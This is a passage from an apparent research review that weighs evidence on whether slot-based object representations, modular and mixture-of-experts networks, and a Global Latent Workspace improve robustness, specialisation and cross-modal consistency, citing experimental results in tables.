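All the models failed on new shapes because a block's shape determines how it moves when pushed. A model can recognise the block and still fail if it has learned the wrong physics. In a related example, *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) reports that DINO-WM's success on PushT fell from 78% to 54% under one set of shifts and to 22% under another. The shifts include rotation and gain, which affect what the agent's actions do more than how the scene looks. A method that detects the mismatch and compensates for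 it restored success to 72% and 68% while the world model stayed frozen. The frozen features evidently still contained most of the information the planner needed, but they could not prevent failures when the effects of its actions changed.

### How much the quality of the slots matters

If slots help by separating objects, better separation should lead to better planning. Nazirjonov and colleagues saved the slot encoder at several points in training and built a world model on each version, keeping everything else fixed. On PushT, planning success correlated with two measures of slot quality, the adjusted Rand index on object pixels ($r=0.96$) and the overlap between slots and true objects ($r=0.94$). Success levelled off once the slots were good. On the Cube task it levelled off early, partly because the large robot arm dominates both measures, while the small cube that matters for the task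 adds little.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because later versions of the encoder have had more training overall, and other improvements from that training could have raised planning success. A second comparison also favors better separation. VideoSAUR, an older slot encoder, splits objects across slots and mixes them with the background. With the same basic world model, it reached 74.7%, against 84.7% for SlotContrast, but the SlotContrast version used the newer DINOv3 features, which could explain some of the gap.

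Other inputs and training could make up for poor slots. VideoSAUR reached 85.3% when the world model also received the agent's own position readings and had to predict one hidden slot from the others during training. Without the position readings, hiding slots lowered SlotContrast's success from 84.7% to 72.0% with one hidden slot and to 34.0% with two. Clean slots were therefore useful here, but position readings combined with hiding one slot during training did about as well.

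### Robot arms

Three studies led by Alexandre Chapin at the École Centrale de Lyon favour slots for controlling robots. The first, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, used a simulated arm that learned from 2,000 expert demonstrations per task. Its success rates for pushing a red cube to a target, in per cent, were:

| Condition | R3M (single vector) | Slots |
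|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 88 | 69 |
| New colours for irrelevant objects | 26 | 55 |
| New background colours | 70 | 60 |
| New sizes for irrelevant objects | 76 | 56 |

R3M, an image model pretrained on first-person videos of people, lost 62 points when the irrelevant objects had new colours, while slots lost only 14. Slots should help most with this kind of shift. R3M stayed ahead in the other conditions. Chapin and colleagues describe the slots' losses as consistently smaller, but with new sizes the slots lost 13 points and R3M lost 12.

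On a second task, lifting the cube to a set position, the slot model scored 56% in familiar scenes and 44% to 51% under the shifts, while R3M never succeeded. A third model, based on DINO, scored zero on every task even without a shift. A shift can't lower a score of zero, so these results don't measure how much a shift harms the baselines. The slot model was also the only one pretrained on images from the tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of slots from that of familiar training data.

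The second study is a better comparison. In *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) froze seven kinds of image encoder and trained the same type of controller on each. The best slot model, built on DINOv2, beat the best model with patch-like features by 9 points on a simulated benchmark of household scenes. On a real low-cost arm, it succeeded 70% of the time against 50%, or about 35 successes against 25, with ten attempts at each of five tasks. They also report that slot models held up better under new lighting, new textures and added clutter.

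But unlike its rivals, the best slot model had slot attention that the researchers had trained on robot recordings, from a collection of over 188,000 trajectories. A matched control would have been an equally small layer without slots, trained on the same recordings. The real-robot result therefore supports slots combined with robot data, and could be due in large part to the data.

The third study, *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026), compared slots with the frozen DINOv2 features they are built on and with a fine-tuned DINOv2. STORM did better than both and was more robust to clutter, textures and lighting. However, each of its slots starts from a word in the robot's instruction, such as "cup", with "robot arm" always added to the list, and pretraining teaches the slots to match these words to parts of images. The controller also receives information about where each slot's object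 is. The comparison shows that this combination improves on DINOv2, but it doesn't isolate the slots' contribution. Chapin and colleagues argue that slots formed without such guidance often fail when there is clutter, which suggests that the guidance contributes a good deal.

### Questions about pictures

Question answering allows tighter control because experimenters can feed slots or patches into the same readout and count the correct answers. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 transformer readouts on 15 kinds of image representation. The readouts had to answer questions such as "How many green objects are made of the same material as the purple cube?"

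With a two-layer readout, DINOSAURv2 beat DINOv2 on two sets of synthetic scenes and one set of real photographs. With five layers or more, DINOv2 almost caught up. DINOv2's patch vectors evidently contained the necessary information, but a small readout couldn't extract it. On a third synthetic dataset, the slots did slightly worse than the patches, probably because DINOSAURv2 was very sensitive to its settings there. These tests used familiar kinds of scenes, so they measure how easily a readout can use slots rather than how robust slots are.

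Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, applied a similar method to new combinations of known properties. In one of their three synthetic worlds, an object has one of eight shapes, eight materials and three sizes, so there are 192 possible objects. They kept 20% of the objects for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total.

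They also built the control that most other studies lack. DINOv2 represents each picture with 256 patch vectors, while DINOSAURv2 uses seven slots. A layer of ordinary attention, trained with the readout, reduced the 256 vectors to seven without making them compete for parts of the picture. Averaged over all nine training sets, the percentages of right answers were:

| Input | Readout | Familiar objects | New combinations | Gap |
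|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 patch vectors | 2 layers | 74.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| 7 vectors, no competition | 2 layers | 72.0 | 55.1 | 16.9 |
| 7 slots | 2 layers | 77.4 | 60.0 | 17.4 |
| 256 patch vectors | 5 layers | 84.7 | 62.7 | 22.1 |
| 7 vectors, no competition | 5 layers | 81.8 | 60.5 | 21.3 |
| 7 slots | 5 layers | 83.1 | 62.0 | 21.1 |

On new combinations, slots beat the size-matched control, seven vectors without competition, by 4.9 points with the small readout and 1.5 points with the large one. Compared with the full set of patch vectors, slots were 3.5 points better with the small readout and 0.7 points worse with the large one. Most of the advantage came from the world with 192 objects. With the small readout, slots beat the size-matched control by 8 to 17 points there and by 1 to 3 points in the other two worlds.

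Most of this improvement isn't robustness in the strict sense, because slots also raise accuracy on familiar objects. The accuracy gap between familiar and new objects is about one point smaller with slots than with patches. Compared with the size-matched control, the gap with slots is half a point larger with the small readout and nearly the same with the large one. Kapl and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between accuracy on familiar and new combinations across all their models. Taori and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers.

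Slots with the large readout sometimes did better than patches. In the world with 192 objects and the middle level of training variety, they were 3.5 points worse on familiar objects but 3.0 points better on new combinations. Using 11 slots instead of seven also helped in that world. The large readout then scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% at the three levels of variety, compared with 85.4%, 70.3% and 55.4% for patches. It did much worse with five slots, since the scenes had up to six objects and a background. Having too few slots may therefore explain part of their apparent weakness with a large readout.

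Even this control is incomplete, because DINOSAURv2 had 300,000 steps of training on the images before the readout was trained on any questions, while the layer without competition was trained only on the questions. Ordinary attention did poorly with the same pretraining, and the researchers could not tell whether it was unsuitable or needed more tuning.

Slots have a clearer advantage when data or computation is limited. Each training step of the readout takes about four times as much computation with patches as with slots. In the easiest version of one world, patches needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots' best score, and three times to beat it by 3.5 points. In the hardest version, patches often failed to catch up even with three times the computation. An earlier workshop paper, *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (Kapl, Mamaghan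 and colleagues, 2025), reported a saving of roughly four to eight times. In another world, patches with the large readout overtook slots only when training used all 40,000 images.

Some errors occur because the readout fails to learn a general rule, and no image representation can prevent them. When Kapl and colleagues gave the larger readout a perfect list of each object's properties, it still fell from 99.6% on familiar objects to 76.2% on new combinations in the hardest version of the world with 192 objects. New backgrounds, however, caused almost no trouble for either slots or patches, so in these scenes the pretrained features already provided the robustness that slots are supposed to add.

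### A language model as the readout

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, used a much larger readout, a language model with about 3 or 7 billion weights. They trained it to answer questions from either seven slots or 196 DINOv2 patch vectors, and then tested it on several benchmarks without further training. The scores with the larger language model, in per cent, include a "blind" version that received random noise instead of a picture:

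| Test | Blind | Slots (DINOSAURv2) | Patches (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about photographs | 45.8 | 66.2 | 74.9 |
| Unusual textures and backgrounds | 51.0 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Choosing the right caption over a near miss | 53.3 | 78.2 | 88.1 |
| Questions whose answer changes with the picture | 0.5 | 6.2 | 9.9 |

Singh and colleagues describe slots as competitive on unusual textures and backgrounds, given how few vectors they use. This is less impressive because the blind model scores 51% without seeing the picture. Patches add 7.4 points to that score, and slots add 5.7. With the smaller language model, patches add 7.0 points and slots add 2.9. Slots therefore keep a good part of the useful information in a far smaller space, but they give no extra robustness on this test.

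Slots trail by ten points on the captions, which test compositional understanding, something their supporters say they should be good at. Without a version of DINOv2 reduced to seven vectors, we can't tell whether slots compress the picture badly or whether seven vectors of any kind are too few for a crowded photograph.

### Cutting the object out of the picture

A system can separate objects without storing them in slots. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from labelled examples, have largely solved the problem of separating objects. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model's outlines had a 29.9% overlap with the true ones, compared with 63.8% and 69.7% for two segmentation models that had never trained on such scenes.

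They then tested whether separation protects a classifier from misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird photographed on land. Their procedure outlines every object, places each on a plain grey background, enlarges it and passes it to CLIP, the image model trained on captions. It then has to decide which cut-out is the main object. One rule picks the cut-out on which five versions of CLIP are least uncertain. The other picks the cut-out that CLIP considers most likely to have the correct label, which is possible only in an experiment because it uses the answer. The results, in per cent, were:

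| Outlines | Choice of cut-out | Waterbirds (worst group) | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, whole picture | None | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| Slot model | Least uncertain | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| Slot model | Correct label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| Segmentation model | Least uncertain | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| Segmentation model | Correct label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The best scores use the correct label to choose the object, so they show what might be possible with a perfect choice rather than what a working system would achieve. Without the label, the improvement from slots disappears on Waterbirds and becomes an eight-point loss on ImageNet-9. The segmentation model also makes ImageNet-9 results worse. On ImageNet-D, whose backgrounds are very misleading, outlines from slots and from the segmentation model both help greatly, with or without the label.

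This is good evidence that isolating an object can make a pretrained model more robust, but that slots aren't the best way to isolate it. Besides the quality of the outlines, a likely reason is that DINOv2 mixes information between patches before slot attention receives them, so the vectors for a bird may already contain information about the water. Cutting the bird out before DINOv2 processes the image keeps the water out of the features.

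The same procedure can test whether the background causes a model's errors. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on animals in unusual surroundings than in usual ones. When segmentation outlines were used to replace the background with grey, the gap was still 8.5 points, even with the correct label used to choose the cut-out. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that many of the photographs of animals in unusual surroundings are harder for reasons other than the background, so a test of misleading backgrounds may partly measure something else.

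### Why the studies disagree

The size of the readout accounts for much of the disagreement. Slots do better than patch features with a two-layer readout, about as well with a five-layer one, and worse when the readout is a language model. A large readout can learn to group patches by itself, so the slots' grouping adds little, and the readout cannot recover any detail that the slots discarded. The planner in Nazirjonov and colleagues' study has no readout and compares predicted and desired vectors directly, so it benefits more from a representation that is already well organised.

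Slots look best when the baseline is a single vector for the whole scene, as in the first robot study and the comparison with LeWM. Their advantage shrinks or disappears when the baseline uses the same pretrained patch vectors. The result also depends on the kind of shift. Slots do best when irrelevant objects change colour, and no representation tested works well when objects move in unfamiliar ways.

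The studies seem to disagree most directly on whether better object separation helps. Nazirjonov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between slot quality and planning success, whereas Singh and colleagues found one of −0.2 between the quality of the outlines and accuracy on general questions. The first correlation is across versions of a single slot encoder, and the second is across four different slot models, too few for a reliable correlation. In the second study, the model with the best outlines also used a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset, which may have damaged its features. The tasks differ as well, since pushing a block depends on where objects are, while answering a question may depend on what they are made of. Clean outlines can therefore help a planner and still be a poor measure of how useful the slots' contents are.

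The best-matched evidence, from Kapl and colleagues, all comes from computer-generated scenes. None of these studies compared seven slots with seven equally well-trained, non-competing vectors on photographs with natural shifts. Adding such vectors as a control in the language-model experiment would show whether competition between slots makes pretrained features more robust or only reduces their size.

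## Whether modules learn separate jobs and whether that helps

Supporters argue that each module should learn its own job, unlike slots, which are interchangeable. Separate weights make this possible, but training has to produce it. Goyal and colleagues saw hints of it when a shared workspace made modules handle more distinct parts of an image. It is hard to test this further on natural data because nobody knows what the right division of labour would be. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) therefore generated data from rules they had chosen, so they could check whether each module had learned one rule.

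### Four models and a known set of rules

In the simplest version, every example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a context label $c$ that names one of $R$ rules. Each rule combines the numbers with its own weights:

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

If rule 1 has weights of 2 and −1 and rule 2 has weights of 0.5 and 3, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. Mittal and colleagues wrote similar rules for recurrent networks, where the label selects the equation that updates a hidden state, and for attention networks, where it determines what each position looks up.

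They compared four models that receive the same inputs but have to learn different amounts of the division of labour. Here $x$ stands for the numbers, $f_m$ is module $m$, and $p_m$ is its activation, its share in the output:

| Model | Output | What training must find |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | $f(x,c)$ | The whole solution, in one network |
| Modular | $\sum_m p_m(x,c)\,f_m(x,c)$ | The rules, who handles which, and that only $c$ matters for this choice |
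| Modular, routed by context | $\sum_m p_m(c)\,f_m(x,c)$ | The rules and who handles which |
| Oracle | $f_c(x,c)$ | The rules only |

With enough capacity, each model can compute anything the models below it in the table can. Mittal and colleagues also gave the four models roughly equal numbers of parameters. If the oracle performs best, it is probably because training the other models failed to find a solution they could have represented.

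### Measuring collapse and specialisation

The rules are equally common and there are as many modules as rules, so each module should do $1/R$ of the work. If $p(m)$ is the share that module $m$ really does, two measures of collapse are

$$C_{\text{avg}}=\frac{R}{R-1}\sum_m\max\Bigl(0,\tfrac1R-p(m)\Bigr),\qquad C_{\text{worst}}=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

Both are 0 when the shares are equal. $C_{\text{avg}}$ reaches 1 when one module does everything, and $C_{\text{worst}}$ reaches 1 as soon as any module goes unused. Specialisation needs a separate measure that compares modules with rules. One of the paper's measures uses the mutual information $I(m;r)$ between the active module and the rule:

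$$S=1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

A score of 0 means each rule has its own module, and 1 means knowing which module is active doesn't help predict the rule.

Suppose that there are four rules and four modules. Module 1 handles rule 1, module 2 handles rule 2, module 4 handles rules 3 and 4, and module 3 never activates. The shares are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2, so $C_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac43\times\tfrac14\approx0.33$ and $C_{\text{worst}}=1$. The active module carries 1.5 bits of information about the rule, out of a possible 2, so $S=0.25$. Two other patterns make useful comparisons:

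| Pattern | $C_{\text{avg}}$ | $C_{\text{worst}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One module unused, one with two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module equally active on every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last pattern shows neither collapse nor specialisation, so a network's equal use of all its modules is not evidence that they do different things.

Another measure, adaptation, checks whether the modules' shares of the data match the rules' shares when some rules become more common than others. If the four rules come to make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, specialised modules should have the same four shares. In the example, the modules have 10%, 20%, 0% and 70%. Sorting both lists and adding up the absolute differences gives 0.6, while perfect specialisation would give 0.

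### What training achieved

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, using five network sizes and tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Every training step used new examples, so the models could not memorise a dataset. The out-of-distribution tests used inputs from a wider range and, for recurrent and attention networks, sequence lengths from 3 to 30 instead of the 10 used in training.

The oracle won most comparisons, and its lead was greatest when there were many rules, both in and out of distribution. The ordinary modular model usually beat the monolithic one, though often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic model sometimes did better. Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules increased. Routing by context alone reduced collapse and slightly improved specialisation, but both remained far from the oracle's level. Learned routing specialised better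 than random routing, but it also collapsed more.

A division of labour seems to be valuable, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find it and is least successful where it would help most. This is a problem for supporters' case because real-world tasks presumably involve more than 32 rules and come without an oracle.

The oracle's lead may overstate the value of specialisation itself, because some of it could come from easier optimisation. The oracle's modules never train on the wrong rule, even at the first step, and it also learned faster. The out-of-distribution tests were also mild, and Mittal and colleagues note that the results often closely tracked those on familiar data. But unlimited training data probably favoured the monolithic model, since built-in structure should matter more when examples are scarce.

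### Why modules collapse

Most later evidence comes from networks with mixture-of-experts layers, which many large language models use. In each of these layers, a small router scores many parallel modules, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs. Because the layer has no shared memory and no broadcast, this evidence is about dividing work among modules, not about the workspace.

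*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes collapse as a self-reinforcing process in which favoured experts train faster, so the router selects them even more. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) explain why in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, using a simplified model in which each training step changes an expert's output in proportion to its routing probability. If two equally good experts start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first receives updates 1.5 times as large, so it improves faster and gains probability. The effect is stronger when the router keeps only the top few experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) point out in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that an unselected expert contributes nothing to the output, and its routing weights get no training signal from that token.

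A neglected expert also recovers slowly, even if it would now be the better choice. For two experts, the equation in Xu and colleagues reduces to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2a$$

where $p$ is the neglected expert's probability and $a$ is the rate at which shifting probability to it would reduce the loss. With the same $a$, the probability rises over 600 times more slowly at $p=0.01$ than at $p=0.5$. The time to recover grows roughly as $1/p$, so an expert that has fallen to 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one at 1%. In their model, no expert's probability stays at zero for ever if the experts keep learning, but a training run may end long before the recovery.

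### Load balancing and its costs

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is its average routing probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one expert per token, equal use gives a sum of 1 (before multiplying by $\lambda$). The shares in the collapsed example, 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2, give 1.5. The penalty does spread tokens more evenly. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025), a measure of imbalance in one language model settled at 2.48 with the penalty and 6.14 without it. But the sum is also 1 when every expert receives a random quarter of every kind of input, so the penalty does not encourage experts to specialise.

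The load-balancing penalty can even work against specialisation. Ahrac and colleagues trained two language models with a billion parameters each that differed only in how they balanced the load across experts. One used the penalty, and the other added a small adjustable bias to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. The router stores a vector for each expert and compares it with every token. In the three layers examined, the average similarity between these vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases. The penalty makes the vectors more similar because it adjusts every expert's vector on every token, including tokens that the expert never processes.

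The harm depends a lot on how many tokens the penalty covers. If it covers a single text in Thai, it pushes Thai tokens towards all the experts. If it covers 64 texts in eight languages, each language can have its own experts while total use stays even. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) makes this argument against balancing within small batches, and Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested it in *MoE Routing Testbed* with 98 training configurations. Balancing over more texts let models combine even use with specialisation better, while it mattered little which of four balancing methods they used. Current models have moved this way. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the whole training batch and DeepSeek-V3 uses biases.

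Biases can also lower performance. Teng, Li and Wen (2026) found in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that a model with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 64.3 on seven language tests with biases and 66.3 with the penalty. They suggest that small batches may explain a similar drop in their smaller models.

### An oracle for natural text

Falke and colleagues repeated the oracle comparison on real text, using Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Their model has 32 experts, four of which process each token, and their reference router reserves four experts for each language. The model did worse with this router than with any learned router when every token went to the experts for its language. It did better than with any learned router they tried when only the half of the tokens most typical of one language were assigned this way and the model could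 freely route the rest, such as digits, names and other shared tokens.

This result agrees with Mittal and colleagues' finding that learned routing falls short of the best possible division. It also shows that a complete division can be harmful when jobs overlap, which the synthetic rules excluded. A designer who knows that text comes in eight languages still doesn't know which tokens those languages share.

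In large models trained on ordinary data, modules divide the work much less cleanly. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded how three language models routed questions from nine subject areas. In the layers it lists, groups of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight, whatever the subject. The highest share went to four of 64 experts, which would have received about 6% under an even split. Silencing such a group in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

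The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not compare it with the effect of silencing other experts. They also measured routing mainly at the last token of each question, where the wording may be much the same in every subject. Specialist terms were spread over many other experts, so experts outside the dominant group may divide some of the work by content.

An expert may also have a job that doesn't match any topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) predicted the routing in the language model gpt-oss-20b from features of each token's internal representation. In one layer, the macro-F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.28 with one feature per token to 0.79 with 128. If each expert handled one clearly defined topic, far fewer features should have been enough.

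### Specialisation, size and ease of training

Specialised modules don't guarantee better results. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) compared two mixture-of-experts classifiers with a standard classifier of equal size on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the experts, the mixtures' modules, became strongly associated with one or two classes, but the mixtures scored 88.2% and the standard classifier 87.9%. The mixtures also took 46 to 48 passes through the data to reach their best accuracy, compared with 35 for the standard classifier. All the models used the same large image network and differed only in the part that turns its features into a label, which left the experts little to improve.

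Size explains much of the gain in some other comparisons. *Mixture of experts architectures for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) studies networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. Widening a standard network to about four times the parameters cut energy errors by 18.1% and force errors by 17.0%. A mixture that used about as many parameters per input as the widened network cut the remaining energy errors by 5.8% and force errors by 6.1%. This additional gain need not come from specialisation, because the mixture had 64 experts to choose from and so stored many more parameters in total.

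*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) removes that advantage by matching total parameters and computation. A carefully designed mixture could still outperform a standard network, but it needed more training data or repeated use of the same data. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), language models that used 10 or 20 million parameters per token did worse as mixtures than as standard networks in every configuration. The mixtures did better only with 20 times the data for the smaller size and five times for the larger. This is evidence against the idea that modules make learning more efficient when data are scarce. Each expert is trained on only some of the tokens, so splitting a network may leave its parts undertrained.

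### Modular networks under distribution shift

Few of these studies test robustness. An early one that did is Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2022), *Neural Attentive Circuits*, which describes a network of up to a thousand or so modules that learn which others to exchange messages with. They started from Perceiver IO, a general-purpose network without modules, and added one element at a time. They trained on small photographs and tested on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of some of the same classes. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

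| Network | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver IO | 58.9 | 17.6 |
| With a separate code for each module | 58.9 | 18.0 |
| With fixed, sparse connections as well | 58.3 | 18.5 |
| With learned connections (best version on renditions) | 60.5 | 20.0 |

The full network gained 2.5 points on renditions, but it also gained 1.7 points on photographs, so the gap between them shrank by less than a point. Fixed sparse connections seem more likely to have improved robustness itself, because they helped on renditions and slightly hurt on photographs, but the effect was only about half a point.

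It is also doubtful that separate jobs explain the improvement. Rahaman and colleagues removed over 80% of the modules from a trained network, starting with the least connected, and lost less than 3% in performance, so most modules had no essential job. Without an extra penalty, training also tended to connect every module to every other, which undid the sparse structure.

A similar doubt applies to GMoE, a mixture-of-experts model designed to handle unfamiliar image styles. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that GMoE's experts produce highly redundant outputs, so any robustness the model has is unlikely to come from a clear division of labour.

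Teng and colleagues come closest to testing whether more specialisation brings more robustness. They trained a language model with a method that gives extra weight to experts with high losses. The experts became more closely tied to particular subject areas (mutual information rose by 12.9%), and their advantage in the areas they preferred grew by 30.2%. On text from six families of tests outside the training data, the model's average loss was 3.157, compared with 3.151 under standard training. The experts' losses became more similar, but the model as a whole was no more robust.

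They also measured what happens when routing goes wrong, by replacing each token's chosen experts with those in the middle of the router's ranking. With standard training, the loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25, a factor of 2.27. With their method, it rose by a factor of 2.22. Replacing the experts for every token is probably much harsher than a natural shift, but the test shows a risk that the supporters' argument leaves out. Specialised modules help with an unfamiliar input only if the router still sends that input to the right one.

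## Whether a shared space makes answers more consistent

When modules' roles are learned during training, the modules often duplicate one another or go unused. The Global Latent Workspace, proposed by VanRullen and Kanai, avoids this by assigning each module's role in advance. One network learns to process images and another text, and both are then frozen. The remaining task is to align their outputs, so that a picture of a green triangle and the words "green triangle" lead to the same answer.

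### Four losses for one common space

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) built a version with two modules in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*. They tested it mainly on Simple Shapes, which contains 500,000 computer-drawn pictures of a single shape, each with a caption and a list of attributes such as size, colour and rotation. A frozen image network compresses each picture into 12 numbers. A frozen language model, with a compression network on top, does the same for the caption. Small encoders, $e_v$ for vision and $e_t$ for text, map these codes into the common space, and small decoders, $d_v$ and $d_t$, map them back. Training at this stage changes only the encoders and decoders.

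Take a picture of a small green triangle pointing left. Let $x$ be its image code and $y$ the code of its caption. Training combines four losses:

| Loss | Compares | Penalises, for example | Needs matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $d_t(e_v(x))$ with $y$ | A text code that means "red triangle" | Yes |
| Reconstruction | $d_v(e_v(x))$ with $x$ | A triangle that comes back from the workspace blue | No |
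| Full cycle | $d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x))))$ with $x$ | A triangle that points right after a trip through text and back | No |
| Contrastive alignment | $e_v(x)$ with $e_t(y)$ | A picture that lies closer to another picture's caption than to its own | Yes |

The first three losses also run in the other direction, starting from the caption.

Reducing one loss can help reduce another. If alignment is perfect, $e_v(x)=e_t(y)$. If the workspace also reconstructs text perfectly, $d_t(e_t(y))=y$. Together, these give $d_t(e_v(x))=y$, which is a correct translation. Unpaired captions can therefore improve translation by improving reconstruction.

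Training still requires some paired examples. There are six ways to match the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and in all six, converting a letter to its number and back returns the same letter, so this check can't identify the correct matching. If the network learns from examples that a goes with 1 and c with 3, only one matching is left. A few pairs can therefore determine many others.

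This version leaves out the original theory's competition between modules and its narrow channel. Only one module writes to the workspace at a time, so the modules don't compete, and the common space is about as wide as a single module's code. The results are therefore evidence about a shared format rather than a narrow channel.

### Which loss does what

With lists of attributes, training on 5,000 pairs plus unpaired examples gave about the same translation quality as training on 30,000 pairs without the cycle losses, a sixfold reduction in the pairs needed. With captions, the reduction was 4.5-fold. On Factory, a second set of pictures showing a table in a simulated factory, the reductions were about sevenfold with attributes and 4.3-fold with captions. On Simple Shapes, the benefit of extra unpaired data levelled off at roughly 50,000 examples.

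To test transfer, Devillers and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a small classifier to pick the odd one out of three pictures. They then gave it descriptions instead of pictures. Their main comparison used four networks with the same encoders and decoders but different losses:

| Losses | Saves paired data | Transfers from pictures to descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | No | Poorly |
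| Translation and alignment | No | Well |
| Translation and full cycle | Yes | Poorly |
| All four | Yes | Well |

The data saving therefore comes from the cycle losses, since it appears whether or not the two encoders use a common format. Transfer depends on alignment, because without it the image and text encoders can place the same content in unrelated positions, and each decoder learns to interpret the positions it receives. The shared space is thus created by a loss rather than by the network's wiring.

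A network can also become consistent without being trained for consistency. The network trained only to translate made smaller errors on the full cycle as the number of pairs grew, because two accurate translations in a row return the original. A cycle loss therefore improves consistency less when pairs are plentiful.

These experiments ran only once per setting, and the pictures are very simple. Another experiment used real photographs with human captions and compared the workspace with a network trained only for alignment, as CLIP is. A simple classifier using the workspace's representations sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 55.7% accuracy, against 50.3% for the alignment-only network. The frozen image network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the result is better evidence that the extra losses preserve what that network had learned than that the workspace generalises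 to a new domain, which is how Devillers and colleagues present it. Training for alignment alone tends to discard that information.

### Acting on a different kind of input

An agent behaves consistently if it acts the same way whether it sees a situation or receives a description of it. Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a table, and in the other, the agent had to move a shape to the centre of a picture and turn it upright. They froze a trained workspace, trained an agent on either images or attributes, and then switched it to the other kind of input without further training.

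The experiments used all the matched pairs for each task and then fewer, a quarter of them for the robot task and a hundredth for the shapes task. The full workspace transferred almost perfectly in all four conditions. Another design, AVAE, which aligns two separate compression networks, matched this only on the shapes task with all the pairs. A network trained only for alignment transferred poorly in every condition, and so did the workspace without its reconstruction and cycle losses.

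This last result seems to conflict with the odd-one-out test, where translation and alignment were enough. Acting may be harder than picking one of three options because an agent makes many choices in a row, so small mismatches between the two encoders can add up. In both studies, changing the losses while keeping the encoders was enough to make transfer succeed or fail.

Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, added a world model, so that the agent could practise on predicted workspace states. They compared it with variants of two standard learning methods: PPO, which learns only from real steps in the environment, and Dreamer, which also learns from imagined ones. On the shapes task, they counted the real steps each agent needed to reach 75% of the best score that any of them achieved:

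| Method | Input | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Images only | Just under 1,000,000 |
| PPO | Separate image and attribute codes | 400,000 |
| PPO | Workspace | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | Images and attributes | About 200,000 |
| Dreamer | Separate image and attribute codes | About 200,000 |
| World model in the workspace | Workspace | 20,000 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both agents use the same frozen compression networks. The tenfold reduction does not count the examples used to train the workspace beforehand. The workspace agent's final score was also slightly below that of the original Dreamer.

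When the experimenters removed either the images or the attributes, the agents with a workspace still solved the task, while the other agents that used both inputs failed completely. But the experimenters set the workspace's mixing weights by hand to give full weight to the remaining input. The workspace had also learned to reconstruct both inputs from any mixture of the two, whereas the other agents had never trained with a missing input. A matched control would be a Dreamer agent that sometimes loses an input during training. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) later trained a small selector to set the weights when some inputs are corrupted, in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*.

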